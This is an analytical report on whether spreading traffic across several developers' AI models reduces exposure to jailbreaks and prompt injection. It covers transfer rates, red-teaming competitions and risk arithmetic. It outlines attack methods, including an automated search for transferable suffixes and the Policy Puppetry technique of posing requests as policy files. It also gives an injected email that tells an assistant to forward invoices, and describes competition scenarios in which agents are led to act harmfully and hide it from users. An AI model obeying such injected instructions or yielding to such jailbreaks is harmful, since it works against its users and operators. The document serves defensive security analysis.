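# Does mixing AI models from several developers limit exposure to cross-vendor jailbreaks?

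## Cross-vendor jailbreaks and the ways of mixing models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a reply. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the leading models, and they train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Businesses that build products on a model add their own rules, usually in standing instructions called a system prompt. A bank, for example, might tell its chatbot not to give medical advice. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse or the business using it told it to refuse.

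Some jailbreaks work on models from more than one developer with little or no change. These cross-vendor jailbreaks matter to any organisation that buys from several developers in the hope that one failure will not affect all its models at once. Buying from several suppliers works as a precaution when the suppliers fail for separate reasons. Whether AI models do is an empirical question, and the benefit also depends on how the organisation combines the models.

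### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

Developers use several layers of defense to stop models from giving forbidden answers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, lists the main ones: training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and replies, and checking the model's reasoning for signs of trouble before any answer goes out. A jailbreak has to get past whichever layers are present, and these vary. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) on its own machines gets the refusal training, but no outside filter unless it adds one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. The lack of outside filters probably explains part of that gap.

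Researchers usually call a jailbreak universal when it works on many requests, and transferable when it works on many models. A jailbreak can have either property without the other, so a narrow one may still work on several vendors' models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic describing the jailbreak behind the June 2026 suspension of its model Claude Fable 5 as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Narrowness in this sense concerns the range of requests, not whether the jailbreak would also have worked on other developers' models.

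In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. For example, an office worker might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message might tell the assistant to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the worker is the victim and has typed nothing wrong, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is normally the attacker. Refusal training gives little protection against prompt injection, because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task that no developer would train a model to refuse, so the model has to identify whose instruction it is following.

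Developers test for jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, and the results can diverge. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in agent settings among the models compared, with the extra production safeguards switched off. On every prompt injection evaluation in the same report, it did about as well as its predecessor or better. Journalists use the terms more loosely. SecurityWeek's headline *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* applies "prompt injection" to something that is mostly a jailbreak. An attacker can also combine the two by including a jailbreak in an injected email to push the agent past a refusal.

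The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed against a given model. A tester takes a list of forbidden requests, puts each one through the attack, sends the results to the model, and has a person or another model judge each reply:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 50 of 200 attempts get a usable answer, the success rate is 25%. Disagreements about this rate are mostly about what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. A judge who accepts any reply that isn't a refusal will report a higher rate than one who demands correct and specific instructions. Retries can matter even more. If an attack works one time in ten, an attacker who sends it ten times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the tries are independent. They are rarely quite independent, because some requests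 are harder than others. Two published rates are therefore comparable only when the testers used the same requests, judge and number of tries.

FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber or biology, and it estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find one. An attack that works on 70% of requests does not count, so a model with "no universal jailbreak found" may still answer many harmful requests. Davies instead measures how long it takes to break a model. Every frontier model in that testing eventually broke, but over six months the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some of them. That difference in time is more useful for choosing models than the fact that they all broke.

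### One jailbreak, many developers

Academic work on cross-vendor jailbreaks starts with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). They used an automated search to find a string of characters that would make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The search scored each candidate string by how likely the model became to begin its reply by agreeing to help, used the model's gradients to pick promising substitutions, kept the best one and repeated the process. Because the search needs access to a model's parameters, Zou and colleagues ran it on open-weight models, chiefly Vicuna. They added up the scores over many requests and more than one model so that the string would not depend on the quirks of a single case. They then tried the strings on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,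 whose parameters they could not access. The strings worked on all three companies' models, though at very different rates.

The strings mostly looked like gibberish, which made them fairly easy to filter, and the models of 2023 have since been replaced. The lasting finding is that an attacker can develop a jailbreak on a model running on their own computer and use it against a model running elsewhere. Zou and colleagues also suggested that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. If that is right, the jailbreaks transferred because the models were similar, even though they came from different developers.

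*Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 for the security company HiddenLayer, describes Policy Puppetry, an attack that people can write by hand without such a search. The attacker formats a request as a policy file, so that the model treats it as a set of rules to follow, and adds role-play and, for some requests, a simple encoding. The HiddenLayer team tested the attack on 21 models listed under eight providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral) and marked all 21 as vulnerable. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models that work through a problem before replying, needed minor adjustments to the prompt. The team also used the method to get a test chatbot to give out a treatment plan, although the operator's system prompt forbade medical advice.

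This is good evidence that one jailbreak could work across every major vendor in the spring of 2025, but poor evidence of how often it worked. McCauley and colleagues report only a yes or no for each model, without success rates or the number of attempts, so a "yes" could mean a single success or success every time. HiddenLayer also sells tools for detecting such attacks and recommends them in the same article. The eight providers' models were not all independent either, since Microsoft's Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's. Still, these caveats don't easily account for the breadth of the result. McCauley and colleagues attribute it to a weakness in how many developers train models on instructions and policy text, and therefore expect it to be difficult to patch. They add that an attacker can use the technique without knowing which model will respond, which should concern anyone who plans to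 hide the choice of model behind a router.

The most recent case has much less evidence behind it. On 24 July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that worked on all the flagship models, but withheld the method. Pliny had made a similar claim about one model, Claude Fable 5, in June. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it shortly after its release, although Anthropic had said that it tested the model extensively, with outside help, to make sure that nobody could jailbreak it easily.

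Five days after the July claim, FAR.AI published the first results of its leaderboard, which are relevant to the claim but do not test it. FAR.AI automatically recombined parts of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four developers' models under identical conditions. An attack that worked across every domain cost an estimated $58 to develop for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either by this method would probably cost more than $14,000. Recombining popular techniques therefore did not produce a jailbreak that worked on all four models. A new technique might, and FAR.AI warns that an expert attacker would likely find far more ways to break them.

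One of the two strong results soon looked less solid. On 3 August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) They do not connect it with Pliny. Seven weeks later, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cyber testing of Opus 5.5. Only a test of Pliny's method on each developer's model could settle whether Pliny's claim was true.

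There are decent reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but there are few good places to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that the main programmes require secrecy without making clear whether the finder may warn a second affected company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received an automated reply. An operator with three suppliers therefore can't count on all three knowing about a shared weakness or fixing it in the same week.

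### Four ways to combine developers' models

A mixed deployment is a system, or a group of systems under one operator, that uses models from more than one developer. The simplest kind divides users or agents among the models. A hospital group might give its receptionists an assistant built on one developer's model and its billing staff an assistant built on another's. Each employee's assistant always uses the same model, and a jailbreak that works only on the first developer's model does not affect the billing assistant.

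Routing chooses a model separately for each request. A shop's help desk could send order-tracking questions to a small, cheap model and complaints to a larger one from a different company. The router may follow a fixed rule, pick at random, or use a classifier trained to predict which model will do best. Anyone who sends several requests, including an attacker, may therefore reach both models.

Fallback means keeping a second model in reserve. For example, a translation app might switch to another developer's model when its usual one times out. SecurityWeek describes a version within a single company, in which Claude Fable 5 automatically hands over to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Security depends heavily on what triggers the switch. Switching after an outage adds little risk, but switching to another developer's model after a refusal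 gives every refused request a second chance to be answered. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, and this kind of system would make the next attempt for them. Anthropic's handover is less risky in this respect because the less capable model could give an attacker less help.

In cross-checking, a second model reviews the first model's work. For example, one developer's model drafts a refund, and another developer's model inspects the customer's message and the planned payment before any money moves. The inspector can be a general-purpose model or a guard model, which is trained to classify prompts or answers as allowed or not. Voting extends this idea to several models. Three models might read an expense claim, with the company paying if at least two approve. In both arrangements, an attacker who fools one model must still get past another. In the other arrangements,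 each answer depends on one model at a time, so fooling that model is enough to compromise the request.

### Why mix, and why doubt it

The argument for mixing is that companies collect different data, train refusals differently and run different filters, so their models ought to have different weaknesses, and an input that defeats one should often fail on the next. FAR.AI's results give this some support, since the costs of identical attacks differed more than a hundredfold between models. Davies also supports it, finding that a model's general capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvements to engineering investment, and companies clearly differ in how much they invest.

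Those are differences in strength, but mixing needs models that fail on different inputs. If the weaker model fails on every input that beats the stronger one, and on many more, an operator would be more secure using the stronger model alone. FAR.AI's announcement gives no figure for how many of the jailbreaks that worked on Grok also worked on Gemini, which an operator mixing those two would want to know.

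The first doubt is that models from different vendors may share weaknesses. Policy Puppetry is the best single example. *Hack One, Hack Them All?*, the abstract of a talk at the Black Hat MEA security conference, argues more generally that jailbreaks often work across vendors with little or no modification. The experiments behind the talk used open-source models, and the abstract describes the evidence as preliminary. It also distinguishes jailbreaks that stop working after an update from those that persist, which suggests that any overlap between two vendors' weaknesses will shift as each releases new models.

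The other doubt is that every added model gives attackers another target, even if no jailbreak works across vendors. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole AI ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest "reachable" models, because attackers look for the easiest model to break. The same applies within one organisation to the extent that an outsider can reach each of its models. By FAR.AI's estimates, an operator who ran everything on Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and then moved half the traffic to Grok 4.5 would have cut the price of a universal jailbreak on that half from more than $14,000 to $58. If the operator had instead required both models to approve every request, the attacker would still have had to get past Fable.

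## Deciding which exposure to reduce and how to calculate it

People who agree that a company should reduce its exposure to jailbreaks can still disagree about adding a second developer's model, because "exposure" has several meanings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses it for how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach a system. Replacing half of an operator's models with another company's does little to that number, but it changes four other quantities:

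- reach, the share of the operator's traffic or agents that one jailbreak compromises
- the chance that an attack breaks at least one model in the mix
- the chance that a single input breaks every model in the mix
- expected harm, the damage an operator should expect over many attacks

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose an operator tests models A and B, from different developers, on the same 1,000 attacks. A fails on 100 of them and B on 200, including 40 on which both fail. So 60 attacks succeed only against A, 160 only against B, and 740 against neither. The operator can run everything on A, or send a random half of its traffic to B.

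| | Everything on A | Half on A, half on B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reach of an attack that works on A | 100% | 70% |
| Attacks that break at least one model | 10% | 26% |
| Attacks that break every model | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes if each attack arrives once | 100 | 150 |

Adding B improves two of the rows and worsens the other two. More attacks now work against at least one model (26%), but the average working attack compromises only about 58% of the traffic. The expected success rate is therefore 15% (26% × 58%), compared with 10% for A alone.

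Exposure also depends on how the operator combines the models. If the operator used B as a fallback whenever A refused, all 260 attacks that beat either model would get through. If both models had to approve each request, only 40 would.

Which quantity to reduce depends on what the attacker wants. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of its address directory. An attacker has to disable all 13 to shut the service down, but may need to get into only one to corrupt its data, if the damage there spreads to the rest. AI deployments vary in the same way. If every assistant in a law firm can open the same client files, breaking any one assistant exposes them, so the firm should care most about the chance that at least one model breaks. If two models must approve each payment, the firm loses money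 only when both fail on the same request.

### The reach of one jailbreak

To calculate reach, start with an attack that someone found on model i. A given request goes to model j with a probability equal to j's share of the traffic. If it does, the attack works with a probability equal to the transfer rate from i to j. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the models gives

reach of an attack found on i = Σⱼ (traffic share of j × transfer rate from i to j)

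The sum includes model i itself. With k models in equal shares, the source model contributes 1/k if the attack always works there. Each of the other k − 1 models contributes t/k if the transfer rate is t for all of them. The total is

reach = (1 + (k − 1)t) ÷ k

| Models in equal shares | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% | 87% |
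| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 84% |

The formula is equivalent to t + (1 − t)/k, so reach never falls below the transfer rate t, however many models the operator adds. Going from two developers to five lowers reach by only 6 percentage points at a transfer rate of 0.8, compared with 24 points at a rate of 0.2.

Schneier (2010) argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that running two operating systems is little better than running one, since real diversity takes many varieties. For reach, this holds when transfer is high but is too pessimistic when transfer is low. At a transfer rate of 0.2, adding a second model cuts reach from 100% to 60%, a larger reduction than any later model provides.

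Unequal traffic shares raise an attack's worst-case reach. If A handles 80% of traffic and B handles 20%, with a transfer rate of 0.2 in both directions, an attack found on A reaches 84% of traffic and one found on B reaches 36%. Attackers are likely to work on the model they meet most often, so an operator who gives a second supplier only a small share gains very little protection. If transfer rates are uniform, equal shares give the lowest worst-case reach.

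Real transfer rates vary between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a transfer matrix from a public attack competition, in which attacks found on robust models spread much further than attacks found on weak ones. Part of such a gap can arise because a stronger model has fewer failures, so the attacks it shares with a weaker model are a larger fraction of them. In the example of A and B, the same 40 shared attacks make up 40% of A's failures and 20% of B's, so the transfer rate is 0.4 from A to B and 0.2 from B to A. Attacks on A, the stronger model, are rarer, but each reaches more of the traffic on average (70%, against 60% for attacks on B).

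The competition's organisers also found that attacks did not always work when rerun on their source models, so a success rate of 1 on the source is a cautious assumption. Differences in setup can lower the rate further. Schneier notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, partly because machines with the same software had different antivirus programs, firewalls and settings. An operator whose chatbots share a model but have different filters and system prompts may likewise find that one jailbreak does not work on all of them. The operator can account for this by replacing the 1 in the formula with the measured success rate on the source model, which is then a fairer baseline for comparison than 100%.

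### Bounds that need no independence

Multiplying two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. In the example, A fails on 10% of attacks and B on 20%, so multiplying gives 2%, but both actually fail on 4%. An operator who knows only the separate rates can still calculate limits on the rate at which both fail, and these hold however much the failures overlap.

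The chance that an attack breaks at least one model is no lower than the highest rate for any single model, because it includes every attack that breaks the weakest model. It is no higher than the sum of the rates, because adding them counts attacks that break several models more than once. For A and B, the range is 20% to 30%, and the true value is 26%.

The chance that an attack breaks every model is at most the lowest rate for any single model, because the attack has to break that model too. For A and B, the maximum is 10%. When the rates are high, there is also a minimum. If two models each fail on 70% of attacks, at least 40% of attacks must break both, because the two rates add up to 140% and the excess over 100% has to be overlap.

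So adding a model cannot lower the chance that at least one model in the mix is jailbroken, or raise the chance that all of them are. Schneier makes the first point about computer networks, arguing that a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its components.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how fast the first risk can grow. OpenClaw lets AI agents run commands on a computer. With one agent, the probability of compromise was 24%. With seven agents, and a rule that the system acts if any one of them proposes an action, it was 86%. If the agents failed independently, it would be 85%. The upper bound is no use here, because seven rates of 24% add up to more than 100%. These figures are for seven agents, not seven vendors, but the same arithmetic applies wherever one failure is enough.

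Similar bounds apply to an attacker's costs. Breaking at least one model in a mix costs as much as breaking the weakest, while a jailbreak that works on every model costs at least as much as breaking the strongest. For an operator using all four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the second cost would have been more than a hundred times the first. An operator can quote either figure for the same system, so it should first say whether it is more concerned about a break of any one model or a jailbreak that works on all of them.

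Littlewood and Strigini show how to tighten the ceiling on joint failure by sorting attacks into types. The operator takes the smaller of the two failure rates within each type, then averages these minimums according to how common the types are. Suppose half of the attacks use role-play and half use encoded text:

| Invented failure rates | Role-play | Encoded text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
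| Model B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Smaller of the two | 2% | 10% | 6% |

The maximum joint failure rate drops from 10% to 6%, even if the models don't fail independently. The improvement comes from choosing models with different weaknesses, which don't show up in the overall averages of 10% and 20%.

All of this requires both models to face the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers often attack each defense separately, redesigning the prompt each time, and then compare which harmful requests got through. If A and B both end up explaining how to pick a certain lock, an attacker can get the information from either, but there may be no single prompt that beats both. This difference matters a lot when both models must approve the same request, and little when the attacker can approach each model separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed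 add that neither measurement predicts what an attacker achieves against the assembled system, because one layer can change the next one's input. Their work concerns safeguards around a single model, but the distinction applies equally to models from several developers.

### What dividing traffic does to expected harm

When an operator divides traffic at random, its expected success rate is the average of the models' rates, weighted by their traffic shares:

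expected success rate = Σⱼ (traffic share of j × success rate on j)

Moving traffic from the safest model to any worse one raises the expected number of successful attacks, because the overall success rate is an average of the models' rates, weighted by their share of traffic. In the example, moving half the traffic from A to B raises the expected number from 100 to 150 per thousand. This result doesn't depend on how much the models' weaknesses overlap, so it would still be 150 if A and B never failed on the same attack.

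Work on ordinary software has reached a similar conclusion. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated attacks on networks and found that diversity does not necessarily make the whole network more secure. The effect depends largely on how vulnerable the added versions are.

Expected harm also depends on how much damage each success does. If B is a less capable model whose answers are a third as useful to an attacker, the 50 successes on A and 100 on B do as much harm as about 83 successes on A. The split would then be slightly better than using A alone. An operator making this argument needs evidence of how useful B's answers are to attackers, as well as B's success rate.

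The weighted average also assumes that attackers keep sending the same attacks after the operator divides the traffic. An attacker who tailors each attack to a particular model may do worse against a random split, since the attack may reach a different model. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when a random split helps for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures and can be fooled by small changes to them. Their attacker submits one altered picture without knowing which of two classifiers will label it.

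Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which the attacker can fool each classifier on its own. Let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single alteration fools both. An even random split beats the safer classifier if and only if

q > |η₁ − η₂|

and the attacker's success rate is then (η₁ + η₂ − q) ÷ 2. If the condition fails, the operator does best to use the safer classifier for everything. With invented rates of 40% and 50%, and q at 30%, an even split brings the success rate down to 30%, well below the safer classifier's 40%.

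If one classifier's rate is more than twice the other's, no random split between the two can do better than the safer one alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that q is hard to make large in practice because alterations tend to transfer between classifiers.

The proof does not depend on how the classifiers work internally, so its logic should also apply to language models behind a random router. But the proof assumes the attacker has only one try, and someone who can resend a request may eventually reach the model the attack was built for. For most public chatbots, the weighted average is the safer planning assumption, and even that underestimates exposure if attackers can retry freely.

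### When several partial failures are better than one total failure

A better reason to divide traffic is that it makes losses vary less. Suppose two hypothetical models each have a 10% chance of a serious break in a given year, independently of each other. An operator who relies on one of them has a 10% chance of losing everything. An operator who divides work equally between them has an 18% chance of losing half and a 1% chance of losing everything. The expected loss is 10% of the operation either way, but dividing the work halves the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around that average, from 0.09 to 0.045. If the two models always broke together, the expected loss would still be 10%, but the variance would stay at 0.09.

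Whether a smoother loss is worth a higher average depends on how damage grows with the share of the service lost. Suppose the earlier percentages are the yearly chances of a serious break, 10% for A, 20% for B and 4% for both, and that losing the whole service costs $10 million. Relying on A alone costs an average of $1 million a year. Splitting the service equally between A and B gives a 22% chance of losing half of it and a 4% chance of losing all of it. If losing half costs $5 million, the split costs an average of $1.5 million a year, so A alone is better. If losing half costs only $1 million, because the remaining assistants handle the urgent work, the split averages $620,000 a year and is better. The two plans break even when losing half costs about $2.7 million.

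The cryptocurrency network Ethereum is a case in which total failure is disproportionately bad. Thousands of computers run the network using several independently written programs, called clients. According to *Client diversity*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, a bug in a client that runs on more than a third of the computers could stop the network from finalising transactions, and a bug in one that runs on two thirds could make it finalise an incorrect record. Operators on the wrong side are also penalised more heavily when more of them fail together. Ethereum therefore has a reason to keep every client below a third of the computers, even if one client is slightly better written than the rest. In 2016 attackers found a way to slow down Geth, the dominant client, and the network kept running on the others while Geth's developers fixed it.

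Diversification can lower the expected loss when simultaneous failures take longer to repair. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* contrasts software with insurance and investment, where diversification usually leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk. In its model of a computer network, a shared vulnerability takes down many machines at once, so repairs take longer and the network loses more working time. Diversity reduces that expected loss, so even a firm that is indifferent to risk should want some. It could do the same for an operator whose staff have to inspect every compromised agent before switching it back on. Repair time probably matters less for a chatbot whose developer can block a jailbreak centrally.

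For some harms, a partial failure is as bad as a total one. If a chatbot gives one person working instructions for a dangerous weapon, it hardly matters that the model handling the other half of the traffic would have refused. Similarly, if every agent can read a secret, one compromised agent is enough to leak it. An operator worried about such harms gains nothing from reducing a jailbreak's reach and should use its safest model for everything, or require more than one model to approve each sensitive request.

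### Why averages mislead when attackers choose

The reach formula gives an average over many attacks, and the individual attacks may all be far from it. In the invented example, attacks that beat A reach 70% of the traffic on average, but 60 of them reach half the traffic and the other 40 reach all of it.

*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, ran every attack against all 14 models and found a similar spread in real data. At its middle difficulty levels, 73 multi-message attacks caused an unpermitted transfer on at least one model. Of these, 33 worked on one model only, 28 on two, eight on three, three on four and one on five. If an operator had divided its agents equally among the 14 models, these attacks would have reached about 13% of them on average, and the most successful attack would have reached 36%. Once attackers learn which attack is the most successful,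 they have little reason to use the others, so an operator should plan for 36%.

Averages over requests have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful prompts while varying a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are. The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. An operator looking only at the average would have missed most of that change. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the average also gives the wrong success rate for repeated attempts, because the chance of success differs between requests.

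Littlewood and Strigini observe that attackers control the mix of attacks a system faces. In the example with two attack types, A looked twice as safe as B. If attackers drop role-play and send only encoded text, A's failure rate rises from 10% to 18%, and B becomes the safer model at 10%. An operator who used only A because of its average would then have the less safe model. This is a reason to compare models on their worst attack types as well as overall.

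Attackers can also redesign their attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares a fixed set of prompts with an attacker allowed ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The layered defense cut successful requests by two thirds with fixed prompts, from 33 to 11, but by only one third against the adaptive attacker, from 72 to 48. An attacker who made the attempts without seeing the replies still got 41 requests through the defense, so most of the increase from 11 to 48 did not require learning from the model's answers.

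Using a different search method can have a similar effect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model let through 3% of requests under one automated attack and 19% under another, although the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other settings of the same two attack methods exposed vulnerable prompts that the best settings missed. A developer who patched only against the best settings could overlook those prompts.

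An average success rate is most misleading for joint failure, because attackers select which attacks to use. In the example, an attack drawn at random from the test set has a 4% chance of beating both A and B, and so of getting through a system that needs both to approve. But an attacker who has found one of the 40 attacks that beat both can reuse it until somebody fixes one of the models. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a low average rate is weak evidence that no such attack exists. An operator who relies on two models also needs to know how long a skilled attacker takes to find an input that beats both.

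## Measuring how often jailbreaks transfer between developers

To estimate how many models a jailbreak will work on, researchers need transfer rates, which they can measure only by trying attacks that beat one model on the others. They have done this on a large scale for prompt injection and on a smaller scale for jailbreaks typed into a chat. Both kinds of attack often transfer between developers' models, but the results conflict on whether an attack found on a weak model will also work on a strong one.

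### How to build a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target model. To fill it in, a tester collects attacks that worked on each source, sends every one of them unchanged to every target, and uses the same judge to decide which ones succeed. Each entry is then

transfer rate from i to j = attacks from i that succeed on j ÷ attacks from i tried on j

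For models A and B in the earlier example, the matrix is:

| | Tried on A | Tried on B |
|---|---|---|
| Found on A | 100% | 40% |
| Found on B | 20% | 100% |

A row shows how far attacks found on one model spread. A column shows how exposed one model is to attacks found elsewhere.

The diagonal entries are 100% because the example assumes that attacks always work again on their source model. In practice some fail, so the tester has to rerun them there too. Suppose A's attacks work 60% of the time when rerun on A and 40% of the time on B. A tester who skipped the rerun on A would credit B with stopping 60% of the attacks, without noticing that A also stops 40% of them when they are rerun.

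The rates also depend on the kind of attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) includes a matrix of this type for attacks transferred from large models to small ones. Strings from the automated search that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 transferred well between most pairs. Prompts from AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable text, transferred less. When each target gave only one reply, attacks on Phi-3-medium, one of the large models, hardly transferred. A transfer rate between two models is therefore an average over the attacks the tester happened to collect.

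### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The most useful public results come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models from nine developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by inviting people to attack them, ran the competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

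In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent had a routine job, such as checking for urgent email or fixing a bug, and the attacker could insert content in one place in the material the agent read. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and conceal it from the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored how well the final reply concealed it.

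The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% or about 60 of 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini in all 37.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They reran these on the original 13 models and two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Attacks on the most robust model spread furthest:

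| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Across the whole set, attack success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 2.5% overstates how often attacks found on other models worked on Opus, because the set includes 44 attacks found on Opus itself. At least 22 of those 44 worked again, out of roughly 67 successes in total. So at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks found on other models worked on Opus, or 1.7%.

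Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, write in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around". This slightly overstates the pattern, which holds best between the most and least robust models. Sonnet 4.5 was less robust than Opus 4.5, but more than a tenth of the attacks found on Sonnet also worked on Opus.

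Differences in success rates alone would produce much of the asymmetry, as they did with models A and B. Dziemian and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. To estimate the effect of success rates, suppose the same pool of attempts had gone to both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus would fail on 0.5% of the pool, and if 44% to 81% of those attacks also beat Gemini, then 0.22% to 0.41% of the pool would beat both. Gemini would fail on 8.5% of the pool, so the attacks that beat both would be only 3% to 5% of its failures. The low transfer rate measured from Gemini to Opus, somewhere below 10%, is therefore about what we would expect from the success rates alone. This calculation is rough because participants tailored their attempts to particular models.

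Comparing attacks on the same target is more informative. On Gemini 3 Pro, the full set of attacks succeeded 16% of the time, while those found on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time. An attack that beat Opus was therefore unusually likely to beat other robust models too, which makes it less likely that two strong models will have separate weaknesses.

Some attacks worked on many models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text and found that 63 of them used one template, written by a single participant. The template presents the agent's task as a simulation with its own controls, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another group of 19 attacks also worked on nine models, but in only three scenarios. By contrast, the organisers have released 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but did not work on any closed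 model.

### Transfer within one developer's family

An earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Unlike the Arena, it covered instructions that the attacker typed directly as well as those hidden in documents. Gray Swan reported success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%, depending on the model.

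The organisers applied attacks designed for each model to all the others. As they report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks on robust models again transferred best. Transfer was also high between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share of attacks that worked across different models at 15% to 50%. (Zou, of Gray Swan, also co-wrote the 2023 paper on transferable strings.)

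One attack template, reused with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An operator who replaced one Gemini model with another would have gained very little protection against this template. Switching to Cohere or Meta would have helped, but the template would still have worked in a third of the scenarios.

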